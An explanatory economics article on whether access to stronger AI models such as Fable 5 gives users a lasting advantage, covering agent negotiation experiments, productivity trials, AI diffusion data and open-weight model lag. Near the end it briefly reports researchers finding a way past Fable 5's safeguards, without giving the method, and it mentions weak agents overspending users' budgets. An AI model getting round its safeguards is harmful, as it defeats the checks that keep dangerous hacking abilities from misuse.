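*Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) proposes changing taxes in two stages. As wages shrink, governments would rely mainly on taxing what people buy, which taxes capital owners' spending without discouraging investment. Taxes on capital would take over only if autonomous AI systems began absorbing resources that people never consume. In a simple version of the model, the best annual rate for a capital tax is about 4%. Before either stage, governments could buy stakes in AI companies through public funds or give citizens shares directly.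 Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, as the paper's Brookings Institution page discloses, but Anthropic had no input into the paper.

Trammell and Patel accept that a consumption tax could even out spending, but it would leave ownership and the power that comes with it concentrated. They are fairly hopeful about democracies, which would no longer need to let people keep high earnings as a reward for hard work. Drago and Laine are much less hopeful, because voters who do no useful work have lost their main source of leverage. Economic theory can't settle this disagreement. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Sun that whether AI creates a permanent underclass is "basically a societal choice", but would not commit his company's new institute to lobbying for redistribution.

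### A model of the delay

The competition mechanism has received much less formal attention, but a simple model shows what it needs. The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose that what a person can produce with AI grows at a steady rate *g*, and that followers get each model *L* years after leaders do. At time *t* the leader produces e^(gt) and the follower e^(g(t−L)), so the leader's advantage is

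e^(gt) ÷ e^(g(t−L)) = e^(gL).

The time *t* drops out, so the leader's relative advantage never changes. With *g* = 0.5, output grows by about 65% a year, and with *L* = 0.5, followers wait six months. The leader then always produces e^0.25, or about 1.28, times as much as the follower. The absolute gap grows, as it did for the two developers in the launch-week example, but the follower stays six months behind.

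The advantage widens only if growth speeds up, the delay lengthens, or leaders use their early gains to buy a further advantage:

| What changes | Advantage at the start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Growth doubles for everyone (*g* = 1) | 1.28 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| The delay doubles to a year | 1.28 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Leaders reinvest and grow faster (*g* = 0.6 for them alone) | 1.28 | 2.12 | 3.49 |
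| Followers never get another model | 1.28 | 16 | 190 |

A single jump in growth or delay raises the leaders' advantage to a new level, where it stays. The gap keeps widening only if growth keeps accelerating, the delay keeps lengthening, or the leaders' gains compound. The delay lengthens most when followers are shut out completely, because they fall another year behind every year. Paying customers haven't been shut out so far, because they could buy each new version of Fable when it came out.

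Compounding is easiest to imagine for AI companies, which can use their best model to build the next one, as Jeremy Howard feared. It is harder to imagine for a freelancer. The leader in the example could spend the extra income on running Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, but the results would be only slightly better. A rival could also rent the same model next month, so to make the advantage last, the leader has to turn it into something that a rival can't rent, such as loyal clients, private data or savings.

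The model also leaves out how customers choose. A leader who produces 28% more per hour can charge 22% less per job and still earn as much as the follower. If every client picks the cheapest bid, the follower loses all the work and then can't afford the next AI model either. This could turn a modest, stable advantage into a growing delay, particularly for people without savings to get through a bad year.

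### Signs of permanence

Under competition, one of the gap-widening changes would have to continue for years. Replacement would have to close three ways out at once, because a person whom AI has displaced could still live on a new job, on investments or on public support. Most of this is measurable, at least in principle:

- **The delay gets longer.** The relevant figure is the time between a model's release to the best-placed users and the arrival of something equally good at an ordinary price. A constant delay would mean a lasting disadvantage, but not a growing one.
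- **Early users stay ahead after others get the same model.** If their lead disappears within months, access was the whole advantage. If it continues to grow, they have converted it into something more durable.
- **Wages fall and don't recover once investment has caught up.** A few bad years wouldn't be enough, given Korinek and Suh's fourth scenario. Nor would low unemployment prove that all was well. Imas noted that when automation replaced American telephone operators between 1920 and 1940, many of them found other work at lower pay.
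- **Whole supply chains stop needing people, and spending on their products doesn't shrink.** Trammell would track the share of a product's price that goes to capital once the suppliers, and the suppliers' suppliers, are counted too. Even for computers and electronics in the United States, it has stayed at around 50%.
- **Small savers can't buy into the growth.** Signs would include a widening gap between the returns of large and small investors, and a further rise in the share of capital that private firms hold.
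- **Public support shrinks as taxes on wages dry up.** A government that replaced the lost revenue and paid it out could prevent poverty even if all the other signs appeared, although its citizens would then depend on its continuing to pay.

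## Does a stronger model give its user an advantage?

People who complain about Fable 5's price assume that those with the best model get more work done, or strike better deals, than those with the next best. The example of a leader who produces 28% more than a follower used made-up numbers, but experiments with older models have produced real data. They suggest that a stronger model clearly helps when it acts alone for its user, and helps much less when the user works alongside it and decides what to keep.

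People arguing about this often mix up three comparisons. Comparing accountants who write reports with AI to accountants who write them without it shows how much AI helps. Comparing accountants who have a strong model to those who have a weak one shows how much the better model helps. Comparing experienced accountants to beginners, all using the same model, shows whether AI narrows or widens differences in skill. Only the comparison of strong and weak models bears directly on the complaint about Fable 5, because subscribers without it still had Opus 4.8. Most of the best-known trials made one of the other two comparisons.

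### Project Deal

Anthropic ran one of the most relevant experiments six months before it released Fable 5. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a second-hand market among 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what price. AI agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals for them on the company's chat system. Each agent had $100 to spend, and nobody could step in once trading began.

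Anthropic ran the market four times with the same employees and goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Employees exchanged goods after only one run, an all-Opus one in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The trades between Opus and Haiku were only simulated, so no one lost money to a stronger agent.

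The table shows the effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
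| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The average price was about $20, so the better model was worth 12% or 13% of the price to either side. Some individual gaps were much larger. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

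When both sides have Opus, the two price effects nearly cancel out, so giving everyone the better model would leave prices about where they were. But someone who keeps the old model loses money when a trading partner upgrades. Mowshowitz defended the safeguards by arguing that a user sent to Opus 4.8 was no worse off than before. That argument fails for someone bargaining against a person with Fable.

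Anthropic also concluded that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. Participants rated Opus and Haiku deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. With so small a sample, the true share who would prefer Opus could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 76%, which is consistent both with people being unable to tell the difference and with three out of four being able to.

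Participants could at least compare the results of all four runs. In a real market, someone who sold a bike for $38 would have no way of knowing that a better agent could have got $65.

Asking an agent to bargain hard didn't significantly improve its prices, so people with Haiku couldn't easily make up for the weaker model with better instructions. But the participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and the deals agents completed weren't a random sample of possible deals. If Opus was better at finding good opportunities, the price figures may overstate how well it bargained. The two models were also the top and bottom of Anthropic's range, so the gap between them was probably wider than the one between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

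Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel published in September, had agents trade books on behalf of employees at six offices. It re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions. The market's main shortcoming was that the agents didn't know enough about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A longer conversation might have helped some participants as much as a better model, at almost no cost.

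### Negotiations between unequal agents

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found a similar pattern in simulations with no human participants. They had nine models bargain with one another over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. To measure the financial effect of a mismatch between agents, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as the strong agent and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as weak ones. They compared 39 negotiations that ended in a sale under every pairing.

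Sellers with a weak agent received 9.5% less on average than when both sides had strong agents. Buyers with a weak agent paid about 2% more. The 9.5% is a drop in the sale price, so the seller's profit would fall by a larger percentage. A shop that buys an item for $80 and normally sells it for $100 makes $20. If it sells the item for $90.50, it makes $10.50.

Zhu and colleagues give no margins of error for these averages. The average sale was over $1.4 million, so the houses must dominate the result. GPT-3.5 was also about two years older than DeepSeek-R1, and nobody who fell back to Opus 4.8 was that far behind. A second test is more convincing evidence that stronger models get better deals. It compared six sizes of the same Qwen model, and the larger ones generally did better as both buyers and sellers.

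Weak agents also made mistakes that had little to do with bargaining skill. The smaller of the two Qwen models exceeded its user's budget 11.8% of the time, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. No agent overspent when its user could afford the full retail price. This is partly due to the test's design, since an agent can hardly overspend a budget larger than the price, but the overspending still affected the users with the least to spend.

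*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes such losses as a risk to social equality, because people with more resources could dominate others through their agents. It mentions two proposed remedies, a basic agent service for everyone and credentials that would let people's agents deal only with agents of similar ability. Credentials would prevent mismatches between strong and weak agents but might also shut people with weak agents out of the best markets. The paper adds that agents could reduce another inequality, the power that online platforms hold over their users.

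In all of these experiments, the agents bargained without supervision, but *Choose Your Agent* (2026) tested what happens when people can stay involved. Its 243 participants played three bargaining games in groups of three, with help from an AI model that was better than humans at the game. The model served as an advisor in one game, a coach in another, and a delegate that could bargain for them in the third. Participants preferred the advisor to the delegate by 44% to 19%, but the groups' combined gains rose significantly only when they had the delegate. Everyone had the same model, so the experiment doesn't measure the value of a stronger one, but it suggests that people can lose much of a good model's advantage by choosing which of its suggestions to follow.

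### Model strength in paid work

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) looked for the same advantage in office work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a vendor's contract. Each was randomly assigned one of 13 AI models or no AI. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable answer and another $15 if expert graders scored it at least 5 out of 7.

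Having any AI model, rather than none, raised base earnings per minute by 81%. Comparing newer models with older ones, Merali estimates that each year of progress cut the time per task by 8% (p ≈ 0.04). A task that took 25 minutes would take 23 with a model a year newer. In this experiment, that was worth about $14 an hour in base pay, or about $26 including bonuses.

The 8% is probably too high for these tasks because of how Merali drew the trend line. Merali placed the people without AI at the start of the line, in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Since they did worse than the people with AI, the line would have shown progress even if all 13 models had been equally useful. A separate estimate, based on the amount of computing used to train each model, gives a 6% saving for each tenfold increase, but its p-value is about 0.31, so chance could easily explain the result.

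Even if the figure of 8% a year is correct, the advantage is small. In the model of the delay, it would put someone with a six-month lead about 4% ahead, instead of 28%. The stronger model might not even be worth the extra money. In June, the example job cost $7.50 more on Fable 5 than on Opus 4.8, which is about 14 minutes' pay for someone earning $31 an hour. Saving 8% of the person's time would cover that only if the work would otherwise take at least about three hours.

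People did no better work with stronger models. When the models did the tasks alone, stronger ones got better grades, and the best averaged more than 6 out of 7. People using AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had. With the strongest models, they handed in worse work than the AI produced alone, even though submitting its answer unedited would have been faster and earned them more bonuses. Merali concludes that users bring the quality of the results back toward their own standard.

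This might not apply to the kind of work people praised Fable 5 for. Merali's participants used ordinary chatbots with few tools, on tasks that took less than an hour. In Stripe's migration and Taelin's optimisation, an agent worked largely alone. Merali included some tasks that involved several steps and outside tools, but participants mostly had to carry these out themselves. On those tasks, the saving per year of progress was 4.8% and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

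Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, also found that the gap between models narrows when people use them. They analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. GPT-4o improved people's scores by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16, so a 32-point gap between the models shrank to 8 points between their users. The margins of error overlap, so the 8 points may partly be chance, though a difference of that size would matter in an exam.

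The effect of the AI's help depended on how people got it. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed an older experiment in which 1,621 people did a different set of tasks, some with advice from an AI but no way to ask it questions. On every item the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people working alone. People who mostly accept what a model gives them have more to gain from a more accurate one.

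If this pattern holds, a better model will become more valuable as people hand over more of their work. Someone who checks and rewrites each paragraph might do nearly as well with Opus 4.8 as with Fable 5, but the choice of model matters much more to someone who gives an agent a day's programming and accepts the result. However, the evidence comes from very different tasks, and no single experiment here varied both the strength of the model and how much work people left to it.

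### Who gains most from the same model

Early trials, most of which compared workers using AI with workers using none, gave good reason to think AI would reduce inequality between workers. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known results. Among 444 professionals doing writing tasks, ChatGPT helped the weaker writers most. In a trial with 758 consultants, performance rose by about 43% for those who started in the lower half and 17% for those in the upper half. An AI assistant helped 5,172 customer-support agents resolve 15% more issues per hour on average, but novices and less skilled agents gained 30% to 34% and the most experienced gained little. In three experiments with 4,867 software developers, those with an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, and the less experienced benefited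 more.

The people within each of these trials were fairly similar because employers had already selected them. Cruces and colleagues therefore recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina with different levels of education. In late 2025, the participants read an email from an imaginary boss, used several documents to work out what had gone wrong in a business, and wrote a reply proposing a solution. Some had an assistant based on GPT-4.1, and others worked without AI. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group (a standard deviation measures how widely scores vary). With AI, the gap fell by about three quarters, to 0.139.

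The remaining gap seems to come partly from how people used the tool. The more educated participants wrote more detailed prompts and organised the work somewhat better. When everyone then answered questions without AI, the less educated participants who had used it did slightly better than those who hadn't, so they had not let AI do all the work. But they were again 0.200 standard deviations behind the more educated group, so part of AI's equalising effect depended on still having access to it.

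This result didn't depend on having the best AI, though, because GPT-4.1 was no longer OpenAI's top model when the experiment took place. A cheap, older model may be enough to bring less educated workers much closer to their colleagues on a 20-minute office task, as long as those colleagues don't have a much better one.

Other recent studies that Cruces and colleagues cite suggest instead that AI helps people more when they are already experienced or performing well. Records from more than 160,000 software developers show productivity gains concentrated among the experienced, with little sign of a benefit for people early in their careers. The data are observational, so the experienced developers may have adopted AI for different kinds of work. In a field experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs, an AI business assistant had no significant effect on average revenue or profit, though owners who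 were already doing well gained from it and those who were doing badly lost. In a university debating competition, the better debaters gained more from AI.

The difference may lie in how much judgement a task leaves to the user. A support agent can often pass on a suggested answer, but a shop owner has to decide which of many plausible suggestions suits the business. Riedl and Weidmann also suggest that working well with AI is a separate skill from working well alone. The two are correlated, but at least 38% of the variation in people's ability to work with AI is unrelated to how well they work alone. In their data, AI narrowed the gap between people with high and low solo ability by about 59%, but people who were good at inferring what information it had benefited more. So AI might let many weaker workers catch up and still create a new group who fall behind because they use it badly, and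 a cheaper Fable subscription would do little for that group.

### Testing Fable 5 against Opus 4.8

None of these studies compares people using Fable 5 with people using Opus 4.8. Taelin tried both on the same program, but that was one expert doing one task. Anthropic studies what people do with Claude Code and whether they succeed, but these usage records can't isolate the model's effect, because people who choose the most expensive model may be more skilled or may save it for harder work.

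In a useful trial, researchers would recruit people whose work rarely triggers the classifiers, such as analysts and programmers outside security, and randomly assign each of them one of the two models, under a neutral name, for several weeks of normal work. Graders who didn't know which model each person had used would judge the results. Some participants would hand whole jobs to the model and others would work through them with it, to test whether the advantage shrinks when people stay involved.

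The trial would also need to compare the models under two budgets: equal use, to measure how much better Fable 5 is, and equal spending, to test whether someone on a fixed budget is better off with Fable 5 or with twice as many tokens on Opus 4.8. Some participants should compete for the same paying clients, to test whether a small lead wins most of the contracts. Finally, everyone would get Fable 5, and the researchers would check whether the people who had it first stayed ahead.

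Such a trial would need many people if the advantage is small. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16 × (σ ÷ δ)² people, where δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation between individuals. If σ is 0.6 on a logarithmic scale of working time, which is only a guess, detecting an 8% saving would take about 830 people per group with one task each, and detecting the invented 28% advantage would take about 90. The trial would need fewer people if each person did several tasks with both models. The same design would work for the current pair, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

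## Who uses frontier AI and how long a lead lasts

The best model gives its users a lasting advantage only if other people can't soon get one as good. A subscriber on a cheaper plan may only have to wait for a cheaper model to match Fable. Most working-age adults are further behind because they don't use AI at all.

### Who uses AI

Microsoft publishes the broadest estimates of AI use, covering 147 economies. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Microsoft takes anonymous data from its own software, adjusts for the devices people use in each country, and estimates the share of working-age people who use AI tools.

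According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), 17.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1%. The United States, home of Anthropic and OpenAI, came 21st with 31.3%, so living near the companies that make frontier models evidently doesn't get people to use them. The world figure rose to 18.8% in the second quarter, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's next edition.

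Microsoft divides the world into a richer Global North and a poorer Global South:

| Period | North | South | Gap in percentage points | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft calls this a widening divide, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio of use in the North to use in the South has hardly moved. In the latest quarter, use grew slightly faster proportionally in the South than in the North. This is roughly what the constant-delay model predicts.

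At its recent pace, the South is roughly three years behind the North. It still hasn't reached the 22.9% that the North had in early 2025. It gained 3.1 points over the following year and would need about two more years at that rate to get there.

Most of that difference comes from internet access and digital skills rather than the prices of AI models. About 90% of people in the North are online and 70% have basic digital skills, compared with 66% and 48% in the South. If everyone who uses AI has those skills, about 39% of people with basic digital skills use AI in the North and 32% in the South, and the ratio falls from 1.8 to 1.2. This calculation is rough because the percentages cover slightly different populations. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, the gap also widens sharply in countries with a GDP below $20,000 per person, and language matters too. Malawi and Laos use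 less AI than their incomes and internet access would suggest.

A better model can attract people if earlier models worked poorly for them. AI use in South Korea rose from 30.7% in late 2025 to 40.6% in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft links an earlier jump there to the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models.

Developers in the Philippines pay Anthropic the same dollar prices as Americans do. The country isn't among Microsoft's top 25 economies for AI use in the first quarter, so its rate must have been below Italy's 30.2%, the lowest on that list. It also isn't among the 15 economies where use had grown fastest since June 2025, although Thailand, Vietnam and Cambodia are. Even after that growth, only 13.4% of working-age Thais used AI in the second quarter, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

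Microsoft's estimates have limited coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). More importantly for the argument about Fable, the estimates count someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe the same as a programmer who runs agents all day.

The amount of work people give to AI seems to be growing much faster than the number of users. AI agents made 83,000 merged code contributions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026. So the gap between heavy users and everyone else could be widening while the North–South ratio stays the same. Heavy users don't seem to be driving other programmers out of work yet, at least in the United States, where the number of software developers was about 4% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier, though that figure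 doesn't measure changes in pay.

Anthropic's Economic Index comes closer to measuring how much people use AI, but it covers only Claude. It divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country with average use scores 1. In September 2025, Anthropic reported 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Singapore's use per working-age person was 17 times India's. These gaps are far wider than those in Microsoft's data, though a country may score low partly because people there prefer another company's chatbot.

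Microsoft's user share and Anthropic's index don't separate people who pay from people who don't, so they can't show how many people could use Fable. That number must be much smaller than the number of AI users, since Claude's free plan doesn't include Fable. The ratio between North and South is also probably higher among paying users than among all users, because $20 a month is a much larger share of income in the South.

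### How long Fable 5 stayed ahead

Anthropic soon undercut Fable 5 with Claude Opus 5, which cost half as much, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* described the new model as close to Fable 5 in intelligence. By 7 August, Opus 5 was on sale and answering the biology questions that Fable 5 blocked. Fable 5 had been released 59 days earlier and had been offline for 19 of those days.

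In September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) compared the older models with the new one. Buntz's *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1* (2026) and the software company Vellum repeat some of the scores. The Batch's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives results and costs from CursorBench, a coding test by the toolmaker Cursor.

| Test | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
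|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research by agents) | 24.7% | 29.0% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer, with partial credit) | 72.9% | 75.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 57.8% | 56.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 63.8% | 63.6% |
| CursorBench 3.2 | 70.5% | 70.0% |
| Cost per CursorBench task | $17.32 | $8.23 |

Within two months, a customer could get about the same results on these tests for half the money. Subscribers on the $20 Pro plan lost their included use of Fable 5 on 20 July and had Opus 5 in their plan within 18 days.

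Some of Opus 5's lead may come from fewer interruptions by its safeguards, so the scores don't prove that it was the more capable model. Vellum notes that Anthropic's models scored zero on any OSWorld task where their safeguards intervened, and Anthropic expected Opus 5's cybersecurity classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. The distinction matters little to ordinary customers, who could only buy Fable 5 with its classifiers on, but more to organisations with Mythos 5, which Anthropic still found substantially better at exploiting software flaws and stronger at long biology projects.

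Fable moved ahead again on 1 September with Fable 5.1, which scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, nearly twice Opus 5's score. By late October the cheaper Opus line had caught up again, with Opus 5.5 scoring 58 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and Fable 5.1 scoring 53, according to Willison. Fable 5.2 then took the lead back. Someone who bought only Opus was behind for much of this time, but each time waited only about two months for a model that matched the Fable model they had missed.

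### How far behind open-weight models are

Anthropic decides when to sell a cheaper Claude, but it does not control other companies' models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, therefore give a better idea of how long a lead lasts when the leader wants to keep it.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days between the release of an open-weight model's files and the earlier date when a closed model on public sale first scored as well. He uses scores from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps one scale over the years, while the better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests between versions. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the Intelligence Index in June, yet Fable 5.1, a better model, scored only 53 in October.

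Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, became available to download on 4 November and matched Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, came out on 1 December and matched Fable 5, which was then 175 days old. Among earlier flagship models, Llama 3.1 405B had been 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also beat Fable 5's score, so an open-weight model took at most 148 days to reach Fable 5's level. Moonshot charged $2 and $10 per million tokens for K3.1 Pro, a fifth of Fable 5's launch price.

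A delay measured on the day an open-weight model is released understates how long people who depend on these models usually wait. The delay grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

The research group Epoch AI averages the delay over a longer period, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average delay of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on the index. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated three months. For example, Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 in November, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind.

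Epoch AI's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the 8-point gap. A change from three months to four is therefore too small to show that open-weight models are falling further behind.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches a similar answer using data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks that models can finish. It estimates that open models reach a given task length 4.4 months after closed ones. Mozilla, a long-standing advocate of open software, calls its calculation simplified.

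### Why benchmarks may understate the gap

Developers know which public tests buyers look at and can train their models to do well on them. Some test questions also end up in training data. Either would make a model look closer to the frontier than it is on new work.

Håvard Ihle checked this in *How far behind are open models?* (2026) by comparing 9 public benchmarks with 8 private ones. The delay was about twice as long on the private benchmarks. They may also test different skills, so the difference doesn't prove that anyone cheated, but new and private questions are a better guide to unfamiliar work.

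More specialised tests also tend to show longer delays. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photos. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers hacking, as does an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

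| What the tests cover | Source | How far behind open-weight models are |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, on release day | Raschka | About 2 to 6 months |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | 4 months |
| Length of tasks | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Public benchmarks | Ihle | 4 to 6 months |
| Hacking (AI Security Institute) | Semafor | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | Barry | 6 to 7 months |
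| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | About 7 months |
| Private benchmarks | Ihle | 8 to 10 months |

A single score can also hide a weakness that matters a lot to some users. Mozilla reports that an open model scored only two points below Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index, at 30% of the price. But on expert knowledge work, Fable 5 led Kimi K3, the best open-weight model of the summer, by 92 Elo points, which means it would win about 63% of direct comparisons. The two-point gap may also understate Fable 5's lead because Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's classifiers blocked, so the guardrails lowered the score that open models had to match.

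People who can download a model may still be unable to run it. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 27% named hardware costs as a challenge with open models, and 23% named difficult deployment. The best model that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below the leader. Most people will rent an open-weight model from a company that runs it, which is cheap but requires a good internet connection and a way to pay.

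### Old abilities get cheaper, new ones don't

Mozilla estimates that the cheapest model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, costs about a sixtieth of what that ability cost 45 months earlier, which means the price has fallen by roughly two-thirds a year. If the price of Fable 5's abilities fell at the same rate, the $15 programming job from June 2026 would cost $5 a year later and less than $2 a year after that. So far, the price of Fable 5's abilities has fallen faster than this, judging by token prices and benchmark scores.

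Prices may not keep falling. In August the Chinese company DeepSeek raised its output price to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old one, the first time Mozilla recorded a rise in an open model's list price.

The price of the newest abilities has not fallen steadily. Since Opus 4.1, the token price of Anthropic's best public model has gone down, up and down again. A freelancer who is happy with last year's abilities therefore pays less and less, while one who needs to match the best-equipped competitor keeps paying whatever the newest models cost.

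Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that many people, himself included, still pay for the most intelligent model even though open ones have improved, because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. But in August, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to different models, had open weights. OpenRouter's customers have chosen to shop around, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most.

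### Models that nobody outside can buy

All of these delays start on the day a closed model goes on public sale. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI's data list a Google DeepMind mathematics system as "Unreleased", with no score.

The Mythos models are one example of how much this could add. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 63 days before it released Fable 5, and had obviously been using it before then. If Mythos Preview was already about as good as Fable 5, open-weight models needed about 211 days rather than 148 to catch up. That is probably too high, because Anthropic described Mythos 5 as an upgrade, but nobody outside the company can calculate the right number. Anthropic already expected more capable models "in the coming months" when it launched Fable 5.

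An unreleased model doesn't give one freelancer an advantage over another, since neither can use it. But it matters a lot for Jeremy Howard's worry that AI companies use their best models to build the next ones. Testing whether he is right would require knowing how long rivals' best models take to match a company's internal model, and no public data measure that delay.

### Which way the delay is moving

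The public data don't show that the delay keeps growing, which would put people with the best AI further ahead. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Intelligence Index, reports that the delay peaked near 10 months in December 2024 and then shrank to between 2 and 3.5 months. Ihle finds that it was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has been longer since. Epoch's estimate of the average delay has risen by a month. Whether the delay seems to be growing or shrinking depends on the tests and the starting date.

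If progress speeds up, the same delay leaves open models further behind in capability. In Mozilla's data, the length of task that closed models can finish doubles every 5.5 months. Open models are 4.4 months behind, so closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)). If the doubling time halved and the delay stayed the same, closed models could handle tasks about three times as long. The delay would have to shrink to 2.2 months to keep the ratio at 1.74. However, Mozilla finds that open models are improving faster than closed ones, doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year, which seems too optimistic.

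How much the delay hurts someone depends on their work. Mozilla estimates that both open and closed models can do tasks that take a person less than eight hours, and that neither can do tasks that take more than twelve. Having a closed model therefore makes a difference only for tasks between those lengths. A bookkeeper whose tasks take an hour loses little by waiting four months. A programming firm that bids for the largest jobs its AI can handle would always be in that range, even as the range moves, and could keep losing to a competitor with the newest model.

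A lead of a few months matters most clearly in security. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Attackers can use such a model without anyone's permission. If open models take six or seven months to match the hacking skills of closed ones, an organisation outside Anthropic's vetted programmes has about that long to find its own flaws, with weaker tools than programme members have.

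## The June withdrawal and the case for AI sovereignty

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using it. People who can't afford the best model can wait a few months for a cheaper one, but waiting may not help people whom a government has barred. Commentators in several countries feared that whole countries could fall behind, however much they were willing to pay, and called for *AI sovereignty*, a country's ability to use the AI it needs without depending on another state's or company's permission.

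### The order of 12 June

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

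Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. Opus 4.8 and the company's other models stayed available.

The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The letter cited national security but, according to Anthropic, gave no details. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, Anthropic had warned that Mythos-level hacking abilities could do great damage in the wrong hands, and Amazon's report convinced officials that people would soon get around the safeguards that kept those abilities from the public.

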